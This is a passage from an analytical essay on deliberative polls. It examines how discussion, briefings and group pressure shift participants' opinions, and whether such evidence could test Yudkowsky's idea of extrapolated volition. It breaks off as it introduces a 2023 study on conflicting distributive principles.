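| Evaluation by subordinates | 71% | 51% |
| Productivity | 69% | 71% |
| Years of service | 66% | 49% |

Before deliberating, about two-thirds or more of the participants approved of each basis on the list, and the most popular was letting civil servants assess themselves. Afterwards, productivity was the most popular, because it was the only basis that had not lost support. Participants seem to have vaguely favoured every option at first and ranked them only after deliberating.

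With a sample this size, falls of 17 to 20 points are too large to attribute to chance, but the small rise for productivity could easily be chance. The lab's table gives only before-and-after totals, so it doesn't show how many individuals changed their answers or whether people who stayed at home changed theirs too.

In a 2007 deliberative poll in Sofia, Bulgaria, the share of participants who thought the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, and support for closing the Roma schools and busing the children to other schools rose from 42% to 66%. Yet agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" also rose, from 60% to 69%.

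These opinions are consistent if participants came to blame segregation for the condition of the neighbourhoods. An analyst who knew only that more people associated Roma neighbourhoods with crime would probably have predicted more support for separation, but the same belief can support opposite policies, depending on what people think causes the problem.

### When people rank options along the same line

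People can disagree about which option is best and still agree about what kind of choice they face. Suppose a town has to decide whether to spend a lot, a moderate amount or nothing on treating drug addiction, and three residents rank the options like this:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A lot | Moderate | Nothing |
| Ben | Moderate | Nothing | A lot |
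| Cara | Nothing | A lot | Moderate |

Ana and Cara prefer spending a lot to spending a moderate amount, Ana and Ben prefer a moderate amount to nothing, and Ben and Cara prefer nothing to a lot. Whatever the town chooses, two of the three would rather have something else, and if it votes on the options in pairs, the winner depends on which pair comes first. This problem, called a voting cycle, differs from the one in Keren's power station example, where the majority answers to separate yes-or-no questions contradicted one another.

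The options can be arranged on a line from the cheapest to the most expensive. Ana's and Ben's rankings are single-peaked, meaning that each has a favourite point on the line and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Cara's ranking isn't single-peaked, because she puts the middle option last. She may think a half-funded programme would waste money without curing anyone. Reordering the options can't make all three rankings single-peaked, because each option is somebody's last choice, so somebody will always rank the middle one last.

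Suppose Cara then learns that even a moderate programme would help many people. She still wants to spend nothing, but she now prefers a moderate amount to a lot. This makes all three rankings single-peaked along the same line, and the cycle disappears. Ben and Cara prefer a moderate amount to a lot, and Ana and Ben prefer it to nothing, so the moderate amount beats both other options even though nobody has changed their first choice. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings along the same line, the favourite of the voter in the middle beats every other option.

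The political theorist David Miller (2003) argued that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) reported the first empirical test of this idea. It compared people's preferences before and after deliberative polls and found that they moved closer to being single-peaked.

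A natural measure of closeness is the largest share of the group that any single line fits. In the example, that share rises from two-thirds to the whole group. A large group answering at random would score about two-thirds, because any line through three options fits four of the six possible rankings.

List and colleagues found larger increases in single-peakedness on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. We would expect this pattern if participants were working out what an unfamiliar choice was about. A group whose members all rank the options identically is automatically single-peaked, so the researchers also checked whether participants had simply come to agree, and found that greater agreement did not fully explain the increases.

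This finding matters to anyone who wants to use deliberation to discover what a group would choose, because a group caught in a cycle has no stable majority choice. It's less clear that participants find the shared line for themselves. A briefing document that presents three proposals in order of cost already gives them one, and a different document might have led the same people to think about fairness or personal freedom instead.

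### What was left a year later

The researchers questioned the America in One Room participants again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average scores by subject were:

| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
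|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Participants kept a little over a quarter of their original shift on immigration and less than a sixth on the economy. Health was the only topic on which they kept most of it. After the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group's opinions over the same ten months, the lasting effect on policy views seemed to disappear. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded considerably.

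Fishkin and colleagues are not troubled that opinions faded after the weekend when a poll's purpose is to advise on policy. They argue that the poll is meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh, and that participants then went home to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of a bitter election campaign. Their view is reasonable if participants forgot good arguments or heard only one side afterwards. But the opinions might also have faded because they depended on the company and mood of the weekend, and the averages alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

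The participants' voting plans differed much more from the control group's. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Participants were also somewhat more likely to intend to vote.

The researchers think the weekend affected votes a year later, even though its effect on opinions had mostly worn off, because it made people more active citizens. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions worth listening to. By July they also knew more basic political facts, such as which party controlled the Senate. They had not known more at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned these facts afterwards. Their votes also matched their policy views more closely than the control group's did.

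This explanation fits the higher turnout better than it fits the lead for Biden. The control group started about a third of a point more conservative on the policy scale than the participants, with 5 percentage points more Republicans and 11 points more people with no education beyond high school. The researchers adjusted for such differences and still found more support for Biden than they expected, mostly among participants who had started slightly left of centre.

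Biden's share was 15 points higher among participants than in the control group. However, changes of opinion during the weekend were estimated to raise the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 among people who had started slightly left of centre. Most of the difference between the groups must therefore have other causes, and some of it probably reflects who was in each group.

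### How much disagreement remained

Before the Dallas weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican were on opposite sides of the midpoint on all 26 polarized proposals. After four days with the same briefings, experts and discussion groups, they were still on opposite sides on 17. The average gap between the parties shrank from 3.9 points to 3.0 on the ten-point scale, but the difference remained statistically significant on every proposal.

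Another America in One Room, held online in June 2023 to discuss electoral reform, had a similar result. An AI-assisted program moderated the small groups. According to Democracy Journal, Republicans moved from opposing to supporting restoring the vote to felons who had served their sentences, and both parties came to favour letting nonpartisan commissions draw electoral districts. Republicans also moved closer to Democrats on proportional representation and on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, but the parties stayed divided on both. The magazine's reporter suspected that few participants had started with firm views on many of these reforms, which would have made agreement easier to reach than on abortion or taxes.

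In Manchester, participants' opinions did not become more alike overall. Luskin and colleagues combined the crime questions into five scales running from 0 to 1. The standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions are spread around their average, rose on four of them. It rose from 0.157 to 0.180 on punishment, and only slightly on police powers, suspects' rights and self-protection. It fell from 0.176 to 0.136 on the fifth scale, which covered social causes of crime, such as parents spending too little time with their children.

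Part of this pattern comes from the scales. On punishment, the average moved towards the middle, which left people more room to differ. On social causes, the average was already high and rose to 0.835, which pushed people together near the top. Even so, participants became less punitive on average without becoming closer to one another. Members of the small groups didn't consistently converge either, even after listening to each other for hours. Across the 20 groups and five subjects, opinions within a group became more alike in 53 of 100 cases.

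## Whether the changes come from better reflection

Any part of a deliberative poll could change participants' opinions, including the briefing, the experts and the free hotel stay. The result approximates informed public opinion only if information and arguments caused most of the change. openDemocracy's *The problems of deliberative polls* asked organizers to turn their implicit claim that the polls produce better opinions into hypotheses that could be tested with data.

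Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, make that claim precise. They define a person's full-consideration attitude as the one the person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be someone's attitudes before and after the event, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $A^*$ be the full-consideration attitude. Deliberation has helped if

$$|A_2 - A^*| < |A_1 - A^*|.$$

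Nobody can observe $A^*$, so researchers can't check this directly. They can only find out what changed people's minds and judge whether it was likely to bring them closer to $A^*$.

### Information or discussion

The best evidence that the sessions themselves matter comes from the New Haven area in Connecticut, where 133 residents met in March 2002 to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, randomly chose eight small groups to discuss the airport first and eight to discuss revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the same questions before the event, after the first session and at the end.

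The table gives the average changes on scales from −1 to 1. For revenue sharing, a positive number means a shift from local control towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. For the airport, it means a shift from expanding passenger flights towards ending them.

| Topic and period | Discussed revenue sharing first | Discussed the airport first |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, up to the end of the first session | 0.313 | −0.012 |
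| Revenue sharing, rest of the weekend | 0.090 | 0.318 |
| Airport, up to the end of the first session | 0.085 | 0.168 |

By the end of the first session, everyone had received a briefing on both topics, had the same time to talk about them at home, met strangers and questioned experts. But only the people who had discussed revenue sharing had moved towards it, so neither the briefing alone nor the general atmosphere of the weekend can explain their shift. On a second scale, which compared voluntary with compulsory sharing, the two halves differed in the same direction, but the difference could have been due to chance.

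According to the notes to the published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), the option that would beat every other in a pairwise vote changed in each half from state incentives to a voluntary agreement during the period when that half discussed revenue sharing.

People also learned most about the topic they were discussing. By the end of the first session, the share of correct answers about revenue sharing had risen by 40 percentage points among those who had discussed it and by 6 points among the others. We would expect this if learning caused the change in opinion, though the quiz had only a couple of questions on each topic.

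J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, attributes most of the change on revenue sharing to the deliberations themselves. But each session combined a small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, so participants may have learned from the panel and might have changed their minds just as much without talking to one another. Farrar and colleagues list this among the questions they could not answer.

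On the airport, the two halves did not differ significantly, and neither changed much after the first session. Most of the small shift probably happened before anyone arrived. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times, so people had already heard most of the arguments about the airport. In other deliberative polls, opinions have also changed less when participants started out knowing more (a correlation of −0.61 across seven polls). Defenders can say that the uninformed had more to learn, but people who know little about an issue may also be easier to pressure.

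In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) tried to find the cause of the changes by comparing individuals. In May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. Compared with a control group, they became more favourable to immigrants and more willing to fight climate change at the expense of economic growth.

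Sanders tested five explanations. The participants might have been unusually open to changing their minds, a possibility he examined by comparing them with the control group. For the other four, he looked at whether people's opinions changed more if they:

- had learned more facts;
- had been in a group whose members rated its discussion highly;
- had started further from their group's average, and so had more reason to conform;
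- had found the documents, experts, politicians or informal conversations useful for clarifying their thinking.

Only four of several dozen estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce, and one of the four was in the wrong direction. Sanders concluded that the poll had a real effect but that none of these mechanisms explained it.

Sanders's result for knowledge is surprising, because Farrar and colleagues report that in earlier polls the people who knew most at the end tended to have changed their views the most. Sanders got much the same result when he measured final knowledge instead of the amount learned, and when he tested whether learning mattered only in combination with something else, such as a good discussion.

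Still, Sanders's test could easily have missed an effect of learning. He checked whether people who learned more moved in the same direction, such as towards favouring immigration. But one participant may learn that immigrants pay more in taxes than she thought, while another learns that housing is scarcer than he thought. If they move in opposite directions, their changes cancel out in his analysis even though both responded to facts. His measure of discussion quality was also weak, because it relied on participants' own ratings. The project could afford to code the discussions of only seven of the 25 groups.

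The formal sessions can explain only part of the changes, because some occurred before participants arrived or after the event. On a ten-point scale for climate policy, participants had moved 0.42 points by the time they arrived and moved another 0.36 during the event. On immigration, they moved 0.09 points before arriving, 0.08 during the event and 0.15 in the following two months. The two studies give good reason to think the sessions can change opinions on an unfamiliar issue, but they don't establish how much participants gained from talking to each other.

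### Pressure from the group

Sunstein's warning that discussion drives groups to extremes relies on experiments in which people privately record their opinions, discuss the question in a small group (often until the group reaches a decision), and then record their opinions again. If most members lean the same way at the start, the group's average tends to end up further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization, a confusing name because the members' opinions often end up closer together.

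Group polarization has two standard explanations. One is that members who lean the same way mostly think of arguments for their own side, so everyone hears new reasons to go further. The other is that members compare themselves with one another and want to be seen to hold the admired position. People who go further because they heard one-sided arguments are still responding to reasons, so polarization isn't always a sign of social pressure. It can also be an improvement if ignorance had kept people closer to the middle than they would be after full consideration.

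Luskin and colleagues looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. They measured three kinds of change. Homogenization means that the standard deviation of a group's opinions falls. Polarization means that the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale, for example from 0.60 to 0.65, while a move from 0.60 to 0.55 counts as moderation. Domination means that the group's average moves towards the opinions its more advantaged members held at the start.

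| Change | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |
| Domination by well-educated men with higher incomes | 46.6% | −0.015 |

If discussion had no tendency to produce these changes, each would occur about half the time. Only homogenization was more common than that, and it was slight. In a group of 20 people spread widely over the scale, moving one member near each end inwards by a tenth of the scale would reduce the standard deviation by slightly more than the average in the table. Individuals moved by about a fifth of the scale on average, so a lack of movement doesn't explain the small numbers.

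Defenders of deliberative polls attribute these results to the mixed groups and the lack of any collective decision. Moderators discourage even a show of hands. The results are strong evidence against the claim that discussion inevitably makes groups more extreme. Luskin and Fishkin have long run such polls, but their measures are clear and they have made the data public, so others can reanalyse it.

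The evidence on domination is a little harder to interpret. On average, better-educated participants moved 0.057 towards the initial opinions of the others in their groups, while the others moved 0.023 towards the initial opinions of the better educated. Some convergence would occur even if nobody influenced anybody, because chance differences in people's first answers tend to shrink when they answer again. Inequality might also affect who speaks, as it did in Karpowitz and Mendelberg's veil groups, without changing these averages. Luskin and colleagues cite work by Alice Siu, who found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants in deliberative polls spoke for about the same length of time.

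Luskin and colleagues go further and treat the nearly even split between polarization and moderation as a sign that participants were weighing the merits. They argue that like-minded friends and one-sided media push some people's opinions towards the extremes, while ignorance and inattention keep others near the middle. Good deliberation would correct both errors, so some groups would become more extreme and others more moderate. If the two errors are equally common, each change should occur about half the time.

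This argument is much weaker than the case against routine polarization. Nobody has measured whether the two errors are equally common, and a bias in the event could produce the same split. Suppose the organizers unintentionally nudged everyone towards a more liberal immigration policy. Groups that started out liberal would polarize, while groups that started out restrictive would moderate. If the two kinds of group were equally common, the totals would show no sign of a problem, even though no one had changed their mind for a good reason.

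### When equality costs money

Participants in a deliberative poll can support a generous policy without paying for it. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) studied discussion where generosity could cost people money. They randomly assigned the members of each five-person group positions from richest to poorest. Everyone knew their own position, so there was no veil. Each person then privately ranked seven ways of dividing money. The most unequal gave the members 26.50, 16, 11, 5 and 1.50 euros, while the most equal gave everyone 11 euros but reduced the group's total from 60 euros to 55. A randomly drawn member's ranking could decide the payments.

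After the first ranking, 175 participants discussed the options with their group in a ten-minute written chat and ranked them again. They then ranked them a third time for a new group, with whom they had not talked. Ferreira and colleagues scored each ranking from 0 (always preferring the less equal division) to 1 (always preferring the more equal one). These are the average scores of the people who took part in the chats:

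| Position | Before the chat | After the chat | With a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two richest members | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Middle member | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Two poorest members | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Another 65 people saw which options their group members had ranked first and spent the ten minutes writing about the arguments for and against each option instead of chatting. Their average score rose from 0.52 to 0.57, a significantly smaller rise than among those who chatted.

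Ferreira and colleagues attribute the part of the shift that disappeared with the new group to social identity, meaning attachment to the people someone has just talked to. On that reading, attachment explains about half of the total shift and nearly three-quarters of the shift among the rich. They attribute the rest to persuasion and social comparison. Social comparison here means learning what others chose and then moving towards what seems socially admirable. Persuasion and social comparison together had a clear effect, but the experiment was too small to separate them reliably.

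The rich members' reversal is the most worrying finding for anyone who wants to treat people's opinions after a discussion as their considered opinions. The poorest person in the new group stood to receive the same amount as the poorest person in the old one. If the chat had convinced the rich members that such a division was unfair, they should have thought it unfair in the new group too. They may have needed someone to remind them of the arguments, as Ferreira and colleagues concede, but sympathy for particular people seems the more natural explanation.

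The results for the middle members are more favorable to defenders of deliberation. These members received 11 euros under every option, so they had nothing to gain or lose, and most of their shift lasted. The chats also suggest that arguments mattered. Groups made an average of 5.5 arguments about equality or fairness and only 0.5 about the total payout, and members became more egalitarian in groups that made more arguments about equality or fairness. However, a group that is already becoming more egalitarian may also make more of these arguments.

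The experiment gives organizers of deliberative polls a reason to survey people again after they have left their groups, as the researchers did ten months after the Dallas weekend. But it does not show how much attachment affects these polls, because most participants were students, the chats lasted only ten minutes, and luck alone decided who was rich, so nobody could argue that they had earned their share.

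### Who writes the briefing and chooses the experts

People who reflect well can still reach wrong conclusions if the arguments they consider are slanted. Most safeguards in a deliberative poll address slant within the small groups, so they do not help if every group reads the same slanted briefing. Even an advisory board with members from both sides may miss a framing that both sides take for granted.

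The options offered in New Haven show how this could happen. The questionnaire listed local control, a voluntary agreement between towns, state incentives to share revenue, and compulsory sharing. Participants ended up preferring the two moderate forms of sharing to either extreme. They may have had good reasons, but if the list had also included merging the towns' budgets, compulsory sharing might have looked like the moderate choice. The choices people make behind a veil of ignorance similarly depend on which principles are listed.

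Farrar and colleagues, Sanders, and Luskin and colleagues did not compare participants who had read different balanced briefings on the same issue, though that would be the obvious test. In New Haven, only the order of topics varied. Farrar and colleagues explain that organizers hesitate to do more because, if some participants receive a worse briefing, fewer people get the best available treatment and the poll measures informed opinion less precisely. This is a fair objection to testing a poor briefing, but it is much weaker against testing two briefings that experts on both sides consider equally good, since the organizers would have no reason to prefer either.

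### Who comes and what they think is expected

About one in eight of the people first interviewed in the New Haven area attended the event. Near Brussels, the participants were more interested in politics, more knowledgeable, better educated and more likely to be women than the control group. They also viewed immigrants more favourably from the start. Such people might be unusually willing to change their minds.

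Sanders gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of participants so that the group resembled the control group in interest, gender and education. The estimated effect on attitudes to immigrants rose only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41 points. This suggests that imbalances in those characteristics don't explain the effect, but weighting cannot correct for differences in openness to persuasion, which nobody measured. In New Haven, everyone in the comparison had chosen to attend and only the order of topics differed, so selection cannot explain why the two halves diverged on revenue sharing. People who stayed at home might still have reacted differently.

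Participants may also give the answers they think the organizers want, even on a confidential questionnaire. Sanders similarly suggested that liberal-minded academics might create an atmosphere that influences everyone at the event, however hard they try to be neutral.

His evidence was that participants also became more favourable to the European Union, which was not one of the two topics. On a ten-point scale, their evaluation of it rose from 4.68 to 4.99, while the control group's hardly changed. The European Community had paid for the event, including the participants' travel and a modest daily fee, so some may have rated the EU higher out of gratitude. They may also have enjoyed meeting other Europeans, or have concluded that climate change and immigration require decisions at a European level.

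Several facts count against a general liberal bias. An earlier EU-wide deliberative poll, which dealt with Turkey's possible entry, did not have the same effect on attitudes to the EU. In Dallas, Democrats became less enthusiastic about expensive government programmes, a change that a liberal host would be unlikely to want. Participants near Brussels still held their more favourable views of the EU two months later, when they had less reason to be polite. None of this rules out a bias in a particular event. Sanders proposed testing for one by running events that are identical except for the general outlook of their presentation.

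### An experiment to separate learning from influence

A better experiment would begin with people who have already agreed to attend, so that willingness to take part is the same in every condition. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of four conditions:

| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **No briefing** | Surveys only | Moderated small groups without documents or experts |
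| **Briefing** | Documents and recorded answers from experts, which people study alone | The same materials, followed by small groups |

The researchers would test everyone's knowledge, because people also learn facts from each other in discussion. They would repeat the opinion survey several weeks later, when participants had been away from their groups.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between the shares of two conditions that support a policy, each condition needs about

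$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people, if opinion is close to evenly divided and people answer independently. A difference of 20 percentage points requires about 100 people in each condition, so a large deliberative poll could detect it. A difference of 5 points requires nearly 1,600. Members of the same discussion group influence each other's answers, so the conditions with discussion would need more.

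The researchers should also repeat the whole experiment with briefings that separate teams wrote independently, each with advisers from both sides. If people who studied alone changed their minds as much as those who also talked, and in the same direction whichever team wrote the briefing, learning would be the best explanation. If only the people who talked changed their minds, although they had learned no more than the others, the influence of other participants would be more likely. If the direction of the change depended on which team wrote the briefing, the poll would be measuring that team's choices as well as the public's considered opinion.

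## Whether extrapolation can be tested this way

Even an experiment that separated the effects of learning from those of group influence would show only what a weekend of learning does. Extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky describes it, is what people would want after changes that might take years. A defender of it needs some argument that the effects of a weekend are a good guide to the effects of those longer changes.

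Someone who appeals to extrapolation may be claiming only that slightly better conditions move opinion in a certain direction, for example that people who learn more about prisons want to use them less. They may also be claiming that opinion would eventually settle if conditions kept improving, or that what people would want at that point should override what they want now.

A deliberative poll with a control group tests the direction of opinion change fairly directly. It can also give partial evidence about an endpoint, because researchers can improve conditions in steps and check whether opinion seems to approach a stable position. It can't establish authority by itself. Suppose everyone who studied immigration for ten years came to favour the same policy. Someone who hadn't studied it could still ask why that should decide what the government does today, and researchers couldn't answer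 that question with another survey.

### Signs of a stable endpoint

Yudkowsky named three problems that can affect an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives a more serious example, in which someone will wish they were single if they marry and married if they stay single. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

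Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and gave no way to measure them, but they correspond roughly to results that an experimenter could look for:

| Test | What we should see if there is an endpoint | Yudkowsky's term for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | Each further dose of information and discussion changes opinion less | Spread |
| Order | People who get the same information in a different order end up with the same opinions | Spread |
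| Separate samples | Random groups that never meet reach the same result | Spread |
| Convergence | People who began far apart move closer together | Lack of coherence |
| Endorsement | People who began elsewhere accept the change once they know the reasons for it | Distance, or muddle if they would regret either answer |

A question can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, two people might each settle on a firm opinion but disagree forever, so each would reach an endpoint but not a shared one.

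Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require every question to pass the test. He wanted the machine to leave options open where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, and he wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely" where those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. A failure on one question would therefore reduce what the machine does without refuting the proposal. But if nearly all disputed questions failed, the machine would have very little to act on.

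### Smaller and smaller changes

Settling seems the easiest sign to check, since researchers would only have to repeat the weekend and see whether opinion moves less each time. A made-up example shows why it's harder than that. Suppose support for a policy starts at 40% and rises to 52%, 58% and 61% over three rounds of deliberation. The gains are 12, 6 and 3 points. If they keep halving, support approaches

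$$40 + 12 + 6 + 3 + \dots = 40 + \frac{12}{1-\frac{1}{2}} = 64.$$

Now suppose that the third round had brought support to 62% instead. The gains are then 12, 6 and 4 points, which fit the rule that round $n$ adds $12/n$. These gains also get smaller every time, but their sum

$$12\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots\right)$$

grows without limit. Support would pass 100% in the 83rd round, which is impossible, so the pattern would have to break at some point. Nothing in it suggests a stopping place short of unanimity, though.

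| Round | Support if gains halve | Support if gains are $12/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 58 | 58 |
| 3 | 61 | 62 |
| 5 | 63.3 | 67.4 |
| 7 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 64.0 | 75.1 |

After three rounds, the two patterns differ by one percentage point. With 500 respondents, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is too large to tell the patterns apart. Reducing it to one point would take around 9,100 respondents.

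Interviewing the same 500 people every time still leaves a margin of error of nearly 4 points on the net change if 18% of them switch sides between rounds, as happened in Manchester on the presumption of innocence. More rounds would help, because by the seventh the gap between the patterns is more than 7 points, which a sample of 500 would usually reveal. But few people will give up seven weekends to discuss one policy.

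It is also unclear what counts as a further dose of deliberation. Participants who get the same briefing twice will probably change their minds less the second time because they have already read it. Opinion would then level off when the organizers ran out of new arguments, even if it was still far from an endpoint, and it might start moving again if somebody raised a new one.

The polls in Manchester, New Haven, Dallas and near Brussels each brought participants together for one event. The Dallas follow-up surveys measured what happened once deliberation stopped, so we can't use the fading they recorded to predict what a second or third weekend would have done. Testing whether opinion settles would require bringing the same people back several times, with new evidence and arguments on the same questions.

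### The order in which people learn

If people reach different conclusions depending on which information they hear first, then there is more than one thing they would want if they knew more.

The New Haven evidence is somewhat encouraging. After one session, the half who discussed revenue sharing first had shifted much further, but over the whole weekend the two halves shifted by fairly similar amounts, about 0.40 and 0.31. However, Farrar and colleagues varied the order of two topics, and varying the order of arguments about a single topic would be a harder test.

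Evidence from people who have already reflected a great deal is less encouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

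Participants rated how good or bad it was to save five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life. In one case, the rescuer flips a switch that sends the boxcar down a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In another, the rescuer pushes a hiker in front of it. The share of participants who gave the two cases the same rating was 24% when they saw the switch case first and 45% when they saw the pushing case first. People who had just condemned pushing apparently judged the switch more harshly to match.

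The wording of a choice mattered even more. Participants chose between a programme that would save a known number of disaster victims and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on their first boxcar case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection changed their opinions, as only 39% rated the two boxcar cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the effects of order or wording. Neither did expertise, familiarity with the cases or having had a stable opinion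 beforehand.

Better conditions therefore moved opinion in one direction but did not make it any less dependent on the order of the cases. A researcher who had measured only the shift from 54% to 39% might have concluded that people were moving towards their considered view.

Trying to be consistent may even have made the order matter more. Someone who rates pushing first and then adjusts their view of the switch to fit has done roughly what reflective equilibrium recommends. So has someone who starts with the switch and adjusts their view of pushing, yet the two end up with different views, each of them consistent.

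Still, 98 seconds is closer to no reflection than to years of it. The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who remained inclined to think that sufficiently expert people would resist these effects. The evidence for order effects is also weaker for principles than for cases. In the later experiment, 59% of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. The earlier experiment had found a gap of 16 points. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the order effects for judgments about cases.

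Separate samples raise a similar issue, because random groups differ in who speaks and what they say. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups were fairly consistent in the principle they chose and less consistent in the level at which they set the floor, though some of the difference between countries may come from the incomes people had in mind.

Most deliberative polls have one sample and so give one answer, but their randomly formed small groups can serve as separate samples. Researchers could use Luskin and colleagues' public data to check whether the groups' average opinions drift further apart during the weekend than chance would explain. If they do, a participant's final opinion depends partly on which group they were in. A stricter test would give two random samples to two teams of organizers who had no contact with each other.

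### Reflection that divides people

Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people’s fairness judgments*, found that removing some selfishness can push people further apart in their moral views. Many people expect reflection on what is right to bring people closer together, since selfishness and ignorance seem to cause so much disagreement.

The experiment took place at a laboratory in Bonn with 640 people, mostly students. Half of them made 36 choices that affected how much they and a partner would be paid. In each choice, one option paid the decider 10 tokens (worth 10 cents) less than the other and either raised or lowered the partner's payment. In some sessions, participants first looked at all 36 choices without knowing whether they would be the decider or the partner, and privately said which option in each was morally right.

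Answering these questions behind the veil made the deciders less selfish. The average amount they gave up, by Kurschilgen's measure, rose from 37 tokens to 71. The veil also made them disagree more. When deciders were poorer than their partners, the standard deviation of their choices rose from 33 to 44.

Their stated moral opinions show why. Some people thought it right to give up 10 tokens to raise a richer partner's payment from 120 to 204, because that increased the total, while others thought it right to give up 10 tokens to cut a richer partner's payment from 180 to 96, because that reduced inequality. Kurschilgen classed 47% of the deciders as favouring efficiency, 18% as favouring equality, 18% as wanting to help whoever was poorer, and 14% as thinking it right to be selfish. Opinions behind the veil varied more (standard deviation 52) than the choices people made once they knew their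 role (standard deviation 40).

Kurschilgen explains this with a simple model. Each person's choice is a weighted average of the selfish option, the group's usual behaviour and the person's own moral ideal. Call the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If two people differ only in their ideals, $x$ and $y$, the gap between their choices is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\beta+\gamma}\,|x-y|.$$

Suppose their ideals are 100 tokens apart. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, their choices are 50 tokens apart. If reflection raises the last weight from 2 to 6, the gap grows to 75. As that weight keeps rising, the gap approaches 100, but a researcher who watched only one of them would see that person's choices settle on their own ideal.

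The model assumes that reflection makes people care more about their ideals but doesn't change the ideals. That may be fair for an exercise lasting a few minutes, but a defender of extrapolation would say that years of learning should change the ideals too, and that Kurschilgen measured what people already believed. The analysis also included only 83 deciders from the sessions with moral questions, and much of the extra disagreement was between men, who became more concerned with the total, and women, who became more concerned with equality.

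Participants also reflected alone, whereas Yudkowsky ruled out extrapolating the person you would become "in a padded cell", because people influence one another as they develop. In some sessions, Kurschilgen told participants what earlier deciders had chosen, which made no significant difference, but reading percentages on a screen involves much less influence from other people than growing up together does.

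The evidence on whether discussion makes people's views converge is mixed. The parties drew closer in Dallas, but opinions in Manchester did not become more alike. A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* argued that coherence gets harder the further one extrapolates, and suggested combining people's present wishes first and then extrapolating the result. This order and the reverse would probably sometimes give different answers. Someone would then have to choose between them, and the people whose wishes are being extrapolated might disagree about that choice too.

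### Which judgment gives way

Muddle is easier to study than spread, because an experimenter can identify where a person contradicts themselves and ask what they want to do about it. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (*Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, 2023) did this with 2,295 people in the United Kingdom.

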